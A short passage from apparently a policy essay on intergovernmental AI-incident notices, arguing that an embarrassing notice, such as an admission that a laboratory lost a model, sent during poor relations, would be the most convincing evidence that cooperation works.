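Real notices are the strongest evidence that cooperation still works, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to see. The governments could publish a yearly count without the contents, though a count of zero would mean little. The most convincing evidence would be a notice that embarrassed the sender, such as an American admission that a laboratory had lost a model, if it was sent while relations were bad and received a reply.
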